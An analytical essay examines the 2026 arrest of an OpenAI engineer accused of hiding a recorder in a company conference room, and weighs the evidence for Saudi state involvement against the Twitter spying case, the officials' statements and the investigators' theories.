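Saudi Arabia's ambition in AI is hard to dispute given Humain's targets, as is its dependence on foreign suppliers given Humain's purchases from Nvidia. The OpenAI executives' conversations would also fairly clearly help Saudi Arabia, though more with bargaining than with research.

The claim about lawful access is weaker. Alswaha could ask Altman questions directly. The day before they met, he saw Ben Horowitz of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to MCIT's *Communications Minister Discusses Strengthening Saudi Arabia’s AI Partnerships in Silicon Valley* (2026). The firm is an OpenAI shareholder and was discussing whether to invest again, 凤凰网 reported. Saudi officials could also hire former OpenAI staff, who cannot legally share secrets but can use what they have learned about the industry. But none of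 these people would tell a minister the lowest price OpenAI would accept. Lawful access reduces the motive for spying without removing it, and countries on good terms do spy on each other.

The risk of exposure is a bigger problem for the argument. Humain's plans depend on American chips, which the US government can refuse to license. If a US court found that Saudi officials had bugged America's best-known AI company, the kingdom could be denied A:5 status for years, and OpenAI would be unlikely to move its models into Saudi data centres. Suppose the information was worth $100 million and exposure would cost $5 billion. The operation would make sense only if the chance of exposure was below 2 per cent. It was surely higher than that for an untrained engineer with a recorder wrapped in toilet paper.

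Exposure may harm Saudi Arabia less than it seems. Humain's Nvidia expansion became public nine days after the court unsealed the complaint, so the accusation against Alfozan evidently didn't stop American companies from doing business with the kingdom. But nobody had accused a Saudi official of ordering the recording, so we can't tell from that episode how much harm a proven case would do.

The better reply is that people within the Saudi state have different interests. An official or a royal who wanted to impress his superiors would get most of the credit for a good tip, while Humain and the ministry would suffer if he was caught. He might not have thought about export licences. The risk is therefore strong evidence against a decision by the kingdom's top leaders, but much weaker evidence against a request from someone ambitious lower down.

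Even if the first five claims are true, the sixth doesn't follow. China has a stronger reason than Saudi Arabia to want OpenAI's secrets, since it competes directly with American AI companies. The Emirates were about to put billions into OpenAI and would have liked to know what they were investing in. Rival companies and investors had motives as well, so a motive isn't enough to show that Saudi Arabia was behind the recorder. People suspect Saudi Arabia in particular because Alfozan is Saudi and has Saudi contacts, and those facts have innocent explanations.

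Motive is even less useful for choosing among the four accounts. Saudi Arabia's AI plans were public well before September 2026, and they would have been the same whether officials had ordered the recording, Alfozan had made it as a gift for a future employer, or he had only wanted to know what his shares were worth. The plans should make an investigator take state involvement more seriously at the start, much as a large insurance policy makes the police look at the beneficiary, but they can't be counted again as new evidence in this case.

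If anything, these public ambitions make it easier to believe that Alfozan acted on his own. The Saudi press had reported that Humain wanted large customers and that Alswaha had visited Altman, so Alfozan didn't need a handler to tell him. He had said on a podcast that he wanted to bring his experience home, and he could have worked out for himself what would be welcome there.

Saudi Arabia's motive would become real evidence if the recordings closely matched its interests. According to prosecutors, Alfozan sorted his AI-generated transcripts by date and content. If he picked out passages on Humain, Abu Dhabi or export licences, he probably had a Saudi reader in mind, even if that reader hadn't asked for them. He probably didn't if the passages were about OpenAI's share price or his own team. OpenAI's negotiators may also remember whether anyone on the Saudi side seemed to know more than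 they should have.

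## Evidence from precedent: the Saudi agents at Twitter

Saudi Arabia has recruited inside a Silicon Valley company before. In 2014 and 2015, an aide to Mohammed bin Salman, now the crown prince, cultivated two Twitter employees who could look up the private details of anonymous critics of the royal family. A jury convicted one of them, Ahmad Abouammo, in 2022. The other, Ali Alzabarah, fled to Saudi Arabia. The case makes it much more plausible that Saudi officials would try something similar at OpenAI, but it is weak evidence that they did.

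### How the aide recruited Abouammo

Twitter hired Abouammo, a US citizen, in 2013 to look after prominent users in the Middle East and North Africa. Half of its users in the region were Saudi, so keeping important Saudis happy was part of his job. The fullest account of what followed is *United States v. Abouammo* (2024), in which the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld his convictions.

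In June 2014 Abouammo arranged a tour of Twitter's San Francisco offices for some Saudi entrepreneurs and met Bader Binasaker, the prince's "right-hand man", who ran MiSK, the prince's charitable foundation. Binasaker first asked Twitter to verify the prince's account, and a MiSK employee later complained about an impostor. Helping important users with such requests was part of Abouammo's job.

They met again in London that December. Binasaker gave Abouammo a Hublot watch, which Abouammo later tried to sell for $42,000. They also discussed @mujtahidd, a popular anonymous account that accused the royal family of corruption and incompetence. Binasaker then emailed Abouammo a dossier alleging that the account's owner had broken Saudi law by slandering the royals.

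Abouammo began looking up @mujtahidd in Profile Viewer, an internal Twitter tool that showed users' email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. These details can help a government identify an anonymous critic and find out where he lives. In February 2015 Binasaker emailed Abouammo about a second account, @HSANATT, which Twitter had suspended for impersonating a Saudi official, and Abouammo looked that up too.

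The same month, Binasaker wired $100,000 to a Lebanese bank account that Abouammo had recently opened in his father's name. Abouammo brought the money into the United States in small transfers with false descriptions, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. In March he wrote to Binasaker that "we will delete evil my brother", and Binasaker replied with a thumbs-up. Abouammo left Twitter in May, but Binasaker sent him another $100,000 that July and $100,000 more in January 2016.

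At Abouammo's sentencing, a woman testified that the Saudi authorities had detained and tortured her brother, a Red Cross worker, over a satirical Twitter account. He appears to be the al-Sadhan whose 20-year prison sentence Fortune described. Fortune reported that nobody knew how the government had linked him to the account. The testimony therefore shows what Saudi critics risked, but it doesn't prove that a Twitter employee exposed him.

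### Alzabarah's escape and the false invoice

Abouammo introduced Binasaker to Alzabarah, a Saudi engineer at Twitter. Alzabarah met Binasaker in May 2015, the month Abouammo left, and then repeatedly looked up @mujtahidd. Late that year, someone warned Twitter that Saudi operatives had groomed Alzabarah. After the company questioned him, he fled to Saudi Arabia with his family and got a job at MiSK.

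Abouammo stayed in the United States. When two FBI agents visited his home in Seattle in October 2018, he told them that the watch was "plasticky and cheap" and worth about $500, and that Binasaker had paid him $100,000 for consulting. The agents asked for paperwork, so he went upstairs, made a false invoice while they waited, and emailed it to them. The file's metadata showed that he had created it during their visit.

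### Charges, verdict and appeals

In November 2019 a grand jury indicted Abouammo, Alzabarah and Ahmad Almutairi for acting as unregistered Saudi agents. Almutairi ran a Saudi social media company and, according to prosecutors, served as a go-between. Abouammo also faced a charge of falsifying records, and prosecutors added fraud and money-laundering charges in 2020. They did not charge Binasaker. Only Abouammo stood trial, and the jury gave its verdict on 9 August 2022.

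| Charge against Abouammo | Guilty | Not guilty |
|---|---|---|
| Acting as an unregistered foreign agent | 1 | 0 |
| Conspiracy to commit wire and honest-services fraud | 1 | 0 |
| Wire and honest-services fraud | 1 | 5 |
| International money laundering | 2 | 0 |
| Falsifying records | 1 | 0 |

Honest-services fraud here means that an employee cheats an employer of loyal service by taking bribes. The court dismissed nine other wire-fraud counts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The trial judge, Edward Chen, recorded in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *United States v. Abouammo* (2022) that the one wire-fraud conviction concerned a direct message between Abouammo's and Binasaker's Twitter accounts on 9 July 2015.

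Chen sentenced Abouammo to 42 months in prison and three years of supervised release. Law & Crime reported that prosecutors had asked for 87 months. Chen also ordered him to forfeit $242,000, which matches the asking price of the watch plus two of the three payments.

In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit upheld every conviction that Abouammo challenged but threw out his sentence because Chen had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024). Chen was due to sentence him again in June 2025. A year later, the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously reversed the Ninth Circuit on the false invoice count in *Abouammo v. United States* (2026). It held that prosecutors should have tried him on that count in Seattle, where he made the invoice, and not in San Francisco, and it sent the case back to the Ninth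 Circuit. The ruling concerned only where that count should be tried and left his conviction as a Saudi agent in place.

### How prosecutors tied him to the Saudi state

Abouammo argued on appeal that he couldn't have been a foreign agent because Binasaker held no government post. The Ninth Circuit decided that Binasaker's title didn't matter, because he "was acting for the Kingdom, and Abouammo knew this". An expert witness, Kristin Diwan, had told the jury that power in Saudi Arabia "stems from proximity to rule", and that royal foundations such as MiSK advance the aims of a particular royal or of the state. Binasaker used an email address from the prince's private office, and his 2015 application for a diplomatic visa listed the Royal Court as his employer.

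That reasoning could help prosecutors in Alfozan's case, since the Ninth Circuit's rulings bind the court that will try him. The royal who messaged Alfozan could count as the state's representative without holding an office, if prosecutors can show that he spoke for the state and that Alfozan knew he did. Being a royal wouldn't be enough by itself, because the expert's point was about closeness to power.

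Binasaker's requests also pointed to the Saudi government or royal family as the customer, because few others would pay to unmask @mujtahidd. OpenAI's product plans have many possible buyers, so prosecutors lack the equivalent of one of their best pieces of evidence against Abouammo.

Investigators never recovered Abouammo's WhatsApp messages to Binasaker, and Chen acknowledged after the trial that there was "no direct evidence" that Abouammo had passed on what he looked up. The jury had to infer it from the lookups, the payments and his lies, and it convicted him. A jury could also convict Alfozan of working for Saudi Arabia without proof that a recording reached Riyadh, but it would need comparable circumstantial evidence.

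### The two cases compared

| | Twitter | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A watch and $300,000 to Abouammo | None alleged in public |
| Request | Binasaker's emails about two accounts | Job offers from a royal, but no known request for recordings |
| Information | Critics' private details | Executives' talk about technology, products and strategy |
| Royal circle | A close aide to Mohammed bin Salman | An unnamed royal |
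| Flight | Alzabarah fled after Twitter questioned him, while Abouammo stayed | The FBI arrested Alfozan three days before a one-way flight |

The comparison is a little unfair to prosecutors in the OpenAI case. Prosecutors in the Twitter case had about four years between the warning to Twitter and the first charges, and they added the charges based on the payments even later. Eight weeks after Alfozan's arrest, prosecutors may not have found any payments yet. Abouammo also made his payments easier to trace by moving the money into the United States, while a payment into one of Alfozan's Saudi accounts would be harder to find.

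The missing request matters more. In the Twitter case, investigators had Binasaker's emails but not his WhatsApp messages, and the emails were enough to show what he wanted. In Alfozan's case, investigators have WhatsApp messages but have quoted no such request from them. An official could have made the request in person, as Binasaker apparently first did in London. But Binasaker followed up in writing, and an official who wanted regular reports from OpenAI would probably have needed to do the same.

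Binasaker and the royal also wanted different things from their contacts. Abouammo told the FBI that his decision to leave Twitter made Binasaker unhappy, which makes sense if Binasaker valued him for his access. The royal wanted Alfozan to leave OpenAI, as an ordinary recruiter would. But Binasaker kept paying Abouammo after he left, when Binasaker already had Alzabarah inside Twitter.

Alzabarah's new job at MiSK is harder to dismiss, because it shows that an institution close to the crown prince was willing to hire a man who had just fled an investigation in California. If someone made Alfozan a similar promise, the job offers could have been part of a bargain, though prosecutors have not publicly alleged one.

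Whether a suspect fled is a poor test of whether he was working for the state. Abouammo, whom the jury convicted as an agent, didn't run, even though he lied to the FBI. He had a family in Seattle and an American passport, so he had more to lose by leaving than Alzabarah. Alfozan was in a position closer to Alzabarah's, but he had bought his tickets before OpenAI found the recorder.

Binasaker's first contact with Abouammo shows why ordinary business contacts shouldn't be assumed harmless. He came on an office tour and began with requests that Twitter's staff handled every day. According to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026), Alfozan said he belonged to a group of Saudi technology workers who advised organisations in the kingdom, including its social insurance agency. A recruiter could have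 used such a group to find willing engineers, though most people who meet through these groups are presumably just giving advice.

### What one precedent can show

The Twitter case proves that people close to the top of the Saudi state were willing to buy secrets from an American company's staff. They gave a gift, made a specific request and then paid cash. Saudi Arabia's partnership with the United States didn't prevent this, so the partnership alone is not enough reason to dismiss Saudi involvement at OpenAI.

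It is less clear that the same people would spy for commercial reasons. Saudi rulers have long treated criticism of the royal family as a threat, and may take risks to silence it that they wouldn't take for a better price on computing. The publicity from the trial may also have made them more careful. But Binasaker never faced charges, so an ambitious aide might conclude that the risk falls mostly on the employee.

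We also can't estimate from one known case how often a Saudi employee accused of misconduct is working for the state. The Twitter case became famous because a state was involved. Nobody cites as a precedent the engineer, Saudi or not, whose company quietly fired him for copying files to use in his own start-up.

An example with **invented numbers** shows why this matters. Suppose that over ten years American technology companies caught 55 Saudi employees taking or recording confidential information. Five did it at the request of Saudi officials. The other 50 did it without such a request, for money, out of curiosity or to impress a future employer. If we knew only that a man was one of the 55, the chance that he was acting at an official's request would be 5 in 55, or about 9 per cent.

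If only five people had acted without a request, the chance would be 5 in 10, or 50 per cent. The Twitter case fits both versions equally well. It shows that states have recruited some employees, but we also need to know how many other employees misbehaved, and nobody has published a count.

Evidence about the suspect can then raise or lower the figure. Suppose that, among the 55, four of the five state recruits but only ten of the other fifty had been in touch with a royal who wanted to hire them. If our suspect had such a contact, he is one of 14 people, four of whom acted on a request, so the chance that he did rises to 29 per cent. Suppose investigators then read everyone's messages and find a request for secrets in two of those four cases. If they find none in our suspect's messages, he is one of the remaining 12, two of whom acted on a request, and the chance drops to 17 per cent.

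One could fairly object that Alfozan belongs in a much smaller group, because few dishonest employees hide a recorder in a boardroom. If people working for a state are more likely to go that far than people working for themselves, the chance should be higher than in the example. But we can't learn from the Twitter case whether they are, because Abouammo and Alzabarah looked people up in their employer's own systems and didn't plant anything.

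Nationality doesn't reliably show whether someone is working for a foreign government either. Abouammo was a US citizen when Binasaker recruited him. After Alfozan's arrest, Palmer Luckey, who runs the weapons maker Anduril, and the investor Shaun Maguire argued that technology companies should focus on hiring US citizens, according to a Washington Post report that Slashdot quotes.

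## The speed and publicity of the arrest, and Semafor's reading of them

US prosecutors took nearly four years to charge anyone over the Saudi spying at Twitter. The FBI arrested Alfozan nine days after OpenAI found the recorder, and two of Washington's most senior security officials helped announce the arrest. This speed and publicity are good evidence that the US government cares a great deal about AI companies' secrets, but very weak evidence that Saudi Arabia was trying to obtain OpenAI's.

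### Semafor's argument

The morning after the announcement, Goswami (2026) wrote in *Saudi national arrested over alleged planting of recording device at OpenAI*, on the news site Semafor, that "startup espionage has been pursued for far less". He took the FBI's "quick work and public rollout" as a sign of "how high the stakes are for the US government and frontier labs", the companies, such as OpenAI, that build the most capable AI models.

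By the first remark, Goswami may have meant that people have spied on start-ups for much smaller gains, or that the authorities have pursued people who took much less. Either way, he was contrasting a familiar kind of crime with an unusual response to it.

His conclusion is about the stakes, not about who wanted the recordings. But a reader could easily infer from it that the government wouldn't have acted so quickly and publicly unless it thought a foreign state was involved, and that the government is in a position to know. Both inferences need separate evidence.

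### What the officials did

Alfozan first appeared in court on Tuesday 13 October. That afternoon the Justice Department's press office in Washington published its announcement, with a photograph of the recorder.

In its announcement, the U.S. Department of Justice quoted Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, before any prosecutor. He said the case showed why America had to win "the global super intelligence race", praised President Trump for creating a body called the Super Intelligence Force, and thanked the FBI for its "swift action". Kash Patel, the FBI director, said the recorder was there to capture talk about OpenAI's "super intelligence technology". Craig Missakian, the US Attorney, called protecting Bay Area technology "a matter of national security". The Justice Department's counterintelligence section helped with the case, and the announcement referred to NSPM-11,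 a presidential memorandum on AI.

Patel probably borrowed the term "super intelligence" from Trump to describe the research and product plans that prosecutors had listed. The term usually means AI far more capable than any human, but Trump has been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026).

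The counterintelligence section's help shows that investigators took the possibility of a foreign customer seriously, as would be expected with a Saudi suspect who had a one-way ticket to Riyadh. It doesn't show what they had concluded, because counterintelligence specialists are as useful for ruling out a foreign state's involvement as for proving it.

### The memorandum and the task force

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in early June, is mostly about the government's own use of AI. In it, he told the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt commercial models faster, buy from several suppliers, and make sure that no company could switch off a system that soldiers depended on.

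One paragraph, section 4(c), is relevant to theft from companies like OpenAI. Trump gave the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. He named one threat, "malicious distillation attacks", in which someone trains a copycat model on a better model's answers. The government's help could include threat intelligence, staff vetting and better security at data centres.

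DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* that Trump had directed the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with the leading AI companies. The phrase comes from a passage about getting the best models to national-security staff quickly, but closer contact would presumably also make it easier for a company to call the FBI when it found a listening device.

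The memorandum doesn't create a new crime or change what prosecutors must prove. Trump also doesn't name Saudi Arabia or any other foreign country as a threat in it. A reference to NSPM-11 therefore links the arrest to a policy of protecting AI companies, and would be just as apt if the thief had been working for himself.

The dates may explain why officials wanted to mention it. Trump had signed by 8 June, so the 120 days ran out between 29 September and 6 October. OpenAI found the recorder on 30 September. Officials who were supposed to have partnerships with AI companies by then could point to a case in which a company and the FBI had worked together.

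The Super Intelligence Force was newer still. Trump announced it on Sunday 4 October, five days before the arrest, and put Clayton in charge. It is a policy committee rather than a counter-intelligence unit. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep America ahead in AI and to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the Associated Press reported, and it answers to Trump and his chief of staff. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also names Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members.

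### Nine days, three months and four years

| Case | Company's discovery | Arrest or charges | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alfozan, OpenAI | 30 September 2026, when staff found the recorder | Arrest on 9 October 2026 | 9 days |
| Ding, Google | December 2023, when Google noticed the copying | Arrest in March 2024 | Two to three months |
| Alzabarah and Abouammo, Twitter | 2 December 2015, when managers confronted Alzabarah | Charges public on 6 November 2019 | 1,435 days |

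The FBI was therefore much quicker with Alfozan than in the two best-known comparable cases. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but these do not support the idea that a fast arrest is a sign of a foreign state's involvement. The Twitter case was the slowest of the three, and a jury convicted Abouammo of being a Saudi agent. The FBI moved faster against Ding, and the judge in his case found too little evidence that he had meant to help the Chinese government.

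State cases can understandably be slow. When FBI agent Letitia Wu finally swore her complaint against the three Twitter defendants, she accused them all of acting as unregistered foreign agents, which meant connecting them to Saudi officials as well as to Twitter's user records. Burnson (2019), in *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged in Saudi Government Spy Plot*, reported the charges the day they became public. By then Alzabarah had been out of reach for years, so he was no longer a reason to hurry.

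Prosecutors had a much easier job with Alfozan. To charge him with interception, they needed good reason to think that he had put a recorder in a room, but they didn't need to identify a trade secret, a buyer or a government. OpenAI had already gathered most of that evidence, so the company did a good part of the "quick work", though the FBI still had to check the evidence and swear to it.

### The flight on Monday

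Alfozan was also about to fly to Riyadh, on Monday 12 October. That Monday was Columbus Day, a federal holiday, so the FBI arrested him on the last working day before his flight. The US has no extradition treaty with Saudi Arabia, so prosecutors might never have got him back if he had left.

The two earlier cases show why the FBI would have worried about this. After Google's investigator questioned him, Ding resigned and booked a one-way flight to Beijing. The FBI then stepped in, according to SFist. Twitter's managers accused Alzabarah of looking up thousands of users without permission, took his laptop and had him escorted out of the building. That afternoon, he called the man whom BuzzFeed News describes as his handler, who arrived two hours later.

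Alfozan, whom OpenAI had put on leave, also knew that he was under suspicion, and he didn't even need to buy a ticket.

The FBI would have had to act before Alfozan's flight on any of the four accounts. An engineer who bugged a room to time the sale of his shares would have been as hard to bring back from Riyadh as one who did it for a ministry. Suppose the FBI would arrest a man in Alfozan's position before his flight 95 per cent of the time if a state had sent him, and 90 per cent of the time if not. Someone who had put the chance of state direction at 20 per cent should raise it to 21 per cent on hearing of the quick arrest.

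The speed of the arrest is at most weak evidence against state involvement. Investigators who think a suspect has a handler often prefer to watch him for a while and see whom he contacts, and the FBI could have followed Alfozan over the weekend and arrested him at the airport. It may have arrested him sooner because it had no handler in mind, but it could also reasonably have feared that he would destroy evidence or leave by another route.

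### Why announce it so loudly?

Alfozan was in custody by Tuesday, so the flight can't explain the publicity. Some publicity was unavoidable, because courts normally unseal a complaint once the defendant has appeared, and reporters were bound to notice one about a listening device at OpenAI. But the Justice Department also chose to issue a national press release that named the head of American intelligence at the top.

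Clayton would have had a reason to comment on the case even if nobody had suspected a foreign government, because he had just taken over the administration's AI policy, as *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 5 October. Nine days after Trump put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, he had a crime that seemed to show why the country needed such a force, and he made that argument in his first sentence. His presence is therefore not a clear sign that spies were involved, even though he oversees the intelligence agencies and doesn't normally comment on office eavesdropping.

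The FBI had already publicised a crime against OpenAI that April in which no foreign government was suspected. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan who had written about AI causing "our impending extinction", allegedly threw an incendiary device at the home of Sam Altman, the chief executive, and then threatened to burn down the company's headquarters. Fortune (2026) reported that within four days he was facing charges and Matt Cobo, the FBI's acting chief in San Francisco, had spoken about the attack at a press conference. Cobo said the bureau would not tolerate threats against "our nation's innovation leaders", according to HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman’s Home*.

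The quick arrest in the fire-bombing is no surprise because the crime was violent, so the language is the better comparison. Speaking about a man who hated AI, Cobo described the technology industry as a national asset, much as Patel and Missakian did six months later.

Christopher Wray, Patel's predecessor, was blunter than Patel when he commented on Ding's arrest. He called the charges an illustration of how far "affiliates of companies based in the People's Republic of China" would go to steal American innovation. At the time, Ding faced only four counts of ordinary trade-secret theft. Prosecutors later won convictions for economic espionage, but those convictions did not survive the judge's review. An FBI director's statement on the day of an arrest therefore seems a poor guide to what prosecutors will be able to prove about a foreign state.

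Officials would probably have described Alfozan's case differently if he had been an American suspected of working for a rival company. Clayton would have had less reason to bring up "foreign threats", and Patel might not have used the word "counterintelligence". But their reaction to his nationality adds no evidence of Saudi involvement beyond the nationality itself, which was already known.

### The government's priorities and Saudi guilt

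Goswami's conclusion holds up fairly well. The speed of the arrest adds little support, because the flight and OpenAI's evidence mostly explain it. The publicity adds more, because officials don't usually link a crime carrying a five-year maximum sentence to a global technology race, and they did so within days of the president reorganising his AI policy. They wanted the public, and perhaps other engineers, to know that the government would treat the theft of AI secrets as a security matter.

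The stakes for the labs are high whoever Alfozan may have been spying for. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026), published the same day as Goswami's piece, reported researchers' view that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can reach. That advice would be just as useful if he was spying for nobody.

The speed and publicity of the arrest are much weaker evidence of a Saudi customer than of high stakes. Officials had good reasons to act quickly and publicly under all four accounts, so their doing so helps little in choosing among them. They may well have suspected Saudi Arabia, but probably because of Alfozan's passport, his ticket and the Twitter case, which readers can weigh for themselves.

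The best reply is that the government may have known more than it could put in a complaint. American agencies collect intelligence on foreign governments, and in NSPM-11 Trump had told the Director of National Intelligence, a post Clayton later took up, to prioritize foreign AI technology that posed a threat. If those agencies had overheard a Saudi official discussing the recorder, they would have wanted a quick arrest, and prosecutors might still have charged only interception to avoid revealing how the government knew. Patel did thank Clayton for his "support", but he didn't describe it.

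That is possible, but little in the known sequence of events suggests it. Someone warned Twitter about Alzabarah, but OpenAI's own team found the recorder and then called the FBI, so if the agencies had heard about a plot beforehand, they apparently did nothing to stop it. They could have learned of one in the following two weeks. But EconoTimes' *FBI Weighs Additional Economic Espionage Charge in OpenAI Recorder Case* (2026) reports that on 24 October investigators were still assessing whether Alfozan had planned to share information with Saudi officials, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had known the answer on the day of the announcement.

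### A Saudi national, but no Saudi government

The Justice Department's headline included the words "Saudi National," but none of the three officials accused the Saudi government of anything. Missakian's office is willing to accuse governments. In 2025, it announced charges against Liren Lai and Yuance Chen in *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC*, under a heading that named China's Ministry of State Security. The department's counterintelligence section was jointly in charge of that prosecution.

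Five weeks after the Alfozan announcement, Missakian spoke publicly about another case. A grand jury had indicted Igor D'iu, a Russian who allegedly came to the United States covertly to watch employees of a Silicon Valley defence company. Missakian called the alleged surveillance "a state-sponsored operation" to harass the employees because their company was helping Ukraine, according to the Department of Justice's *Russian National Indicted for Acting as a Foreign Agent of Russia* (2026).

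The simplest explanation for the difference is that the charges differed. Prosecutors had accused Lai, Chen and D'iu of acting as agents of a foreign government, so officials could name the government without going beyond the case, whereas Alfozan was accused of hiding a recorder. Justice Department rules also discourage officials from adding accusations that aren't in the public filings, because a jury has yet to hear the case.

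Diplomacy is another possible explanation. Unlike China and Russia, which are American rivals, Saudi Arabia is a partner. It had signed an AI agreement with Washington less than a year before and was buying large numbers of American chips. An administration that wanted those sales to continue would have good reason to avoid accusing the kingdom on thin evidence, and perhaps even on fairly good evidence.

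But the prosecutors' later conduct doesn't fit this explanation well. They described Alfozan's Saudi contacts in the detention memo five days after the announcement, and cited them again in November when they asked the court to send him back to jail, as KQED reported. Anyone trying to spare Saudi Arabia embarrassment would have left much of that out, or at least kept the word "Saudi" out of the headline. Prosecutors seem to have brought up the Saudi connection when they needed it for a legal argument, such as flight risk.

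The Twitter case also counts against it. Saudi Arabia was an American partner in 2019, and Trump was president then too, yet prosecutors openly charged three men with acting as Saudi agents. They did not charge Binasaker, the crown prince's aide. If the partnership is protecting anyone in the OpenAI case, it is more likely to affect whether prosecutors charge a Saudi official than what they write about Alfozan.

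## What investigators and outside experts said about Saudi involvement

On 24 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the FBI was considering charging Alfozan with economic espionage and trade-secret theft. A law enforcement official told the newspaper that investigators were examining whether he had obtained confidential information to offer to the Saudi government, even if nobody had recruited him. This self-started account is more modest than the claim an anonymous Middle East expert made in a Washington Post story nine days earlier, that the Saudi state was almost certainly involved. The official's colleagues had been reading Alfozan's messages, while the expert presumably had only the complaint and news reports to go on.

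### The FBI's theory

Other outlets repeated the Journal's report with varying caution. *WSJ* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, began by saying that the FBI suspects Alfozan of economic espionage and of passing confidential information to Saudi Arabia, and mentioned only later that he may not have acted on Saudi orders. The Jerusalem Post wrote that investigators were looking into that suspicion and might never bring further charges. EconoTimes noted that the inquiry concerned what Alfozan intended, and reported no completed transfer of information.

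The cautious versions are probably closer to the truth. Even in late November, in the passages reporters described, prosecutors didn't say that anyone in Saudi Arabia had received a recording.

The royal had been trying to recruit Alfozan to an AI project, so the official must have meant that perhaps nobody had "recruited" him to gather information. If the royal's enthusiasm gave Alfozan the idea without either man mentioning secrets, the case would fall between the account in which Alfozan started on his own and the one in which he was encouraged.

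The FBI's theory that Alfozan planned to surprise Riyadh with a gift may not be the bureau's best guess about what happened. Investigators look for charges that prosecutors can prove, and economic espionage doesn't require a request from a foreign government. Prosecutors therefore wouldn't need a witness or document from Saudi Arabia to prove this theory. An agent who privately thought a Saudi official had ordered the recording might still start with it.

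The charges under consideration are some evidence, at least as of late October, against the idea that the recording was done on instructions from Riyadh. If investigators had found such instructions, the natural charge would have been acting as an unregistered foreign agent, and the summaries of the Journal's report don't mention that charge.

The theory that Alfozan acted on his own initiative would be hard to prove. The FBI arrested him three days before his flight, so if he meant to make his offer in person, he never got the chance and may never have written it down. Prosecutors would have to convince a jury that he planned to make the offer after he landed and that he already had this plan when he made the recordings. The case against Ding failed on the second point.

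### OpenAI's inquiry

The Jerusalem Post reported that OpenAI was running its own investigation. More than two weeks after the arrest, according to a person familiar with the investigation, the company was still examining what the recorder had captured and whether the incident was corporate espionage or state-sponsored intelligence gathering.

OpenAI is well placed to find out what Alfozan could have learned. It has the conference room's calendar and can ask the executives what they discussed there. *OpenAI spy scandal marks new front in espionage* (Leavy, 2026) reports that the builder used OpenAI's own chatbot, so the company may also have his questions about the recorder.

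Finding out who wanted the information is much harder for OpenAI. The company can't get a warrant for Alfozan's WhatsApp messages or bank accounts, so unless the FBI shares what it finds, OpenAI has to infer the answer from what he took. That could help if he was interested only in, say, one set of negotiations.

The company also has its own interests in the answer. Being targeted by a foreign state is less embarrassing than having an ordinary employee bug your executives for his own reasons. But OpenAI had just been talking to a Saudi minister about data centres, and it wouldn't want to accuse his government without very good evidence. It's hard to say which interest is stronger, so any conclusion OpenAI publishes will be only as credible as the evidence published with it.

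### The defence's answer

Alfozan's lawyer responded the day after the announcement. *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (Forlini, 2026) also quotes the lawyer calling the arrest a "surprise" and saying that Alfozan was "proud" to work at OpenAI and that the flight to Saudi Arabia was "prepaid".

Almost any defence lawyer would call the allegations out of character. The remark about the flight is more useful because the airline's records can confirm it, and it fits the defence's later statement that Alfozan bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation. If he was proud of his job, that is weak evidence against a grievance as his motive, but a proud employee could still want to know what his shares will be worth.

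After the Journal's report, William Pernik, who represented Alfozan at the October bail hearing, said he had received no indication that prosecutors were considering more charges. But prosecutors had warned in the detention memo that more might follow, so Pernik may have meant that nobody had told him which ones. He added that his client would fight the allegations "in court, not in the press".

Alfozan's silence is sensible for a defendant, but it leaves the public without his explanation of the recorder. He knows better than anyone whether he had a customer. Even if he didn't, he has good reason to keep quiet, because telling reporters that he had bugged the room for private reasons would incriminate him, though it would also clear Saudi Arabia.

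### The Saudi response

The Jerusalem Post quoted no Saudi official in its account of the FBI's theory. The consulate's letter offering to pay Alfozan's bail seems to be the closest thing to a public Saudi position on the case, but it was not about the recorder.

A denial would have been weak evidence, because Saudi officials would deny ordering the recording whether or not they had. Silence is no stronger as evidence, since governments often avoid commenting on a citizen's trial before it starts.

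A detailed answer from the Saudi government would be more useful because investigators could check it. The government could say which AI initiative the royal was promoting, whether he held an official post, and what the communications ministry's representatives discussed with Alfozan on WhatsApp. Prosecutors say they know of these exchanges, so a false answer would be risky.

### Intelligence officials, past and present

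Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, discussed the case on CNBC on 16 October. He was probably better placed than anyone else who spoke publicly to know whether American agencies had overheard talk in Riyadh about the recorder. According to EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026), he linked the case to competition in AI, much as he had in the announcement of the arrest.

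Clayton may have known much more than that. But he couldn't have described an intercepted phone call on television, so he would probably have talked about competition whether or not he had one.

A former CIA official called the case the "tip of the iceberg", a claim about how much spying at AI companies goes unnoticed. It could be true even if Alfozan had no customer. Former intelligence officers may well know of cases that never became public, but many employees who steal for themselves may also go undetected.

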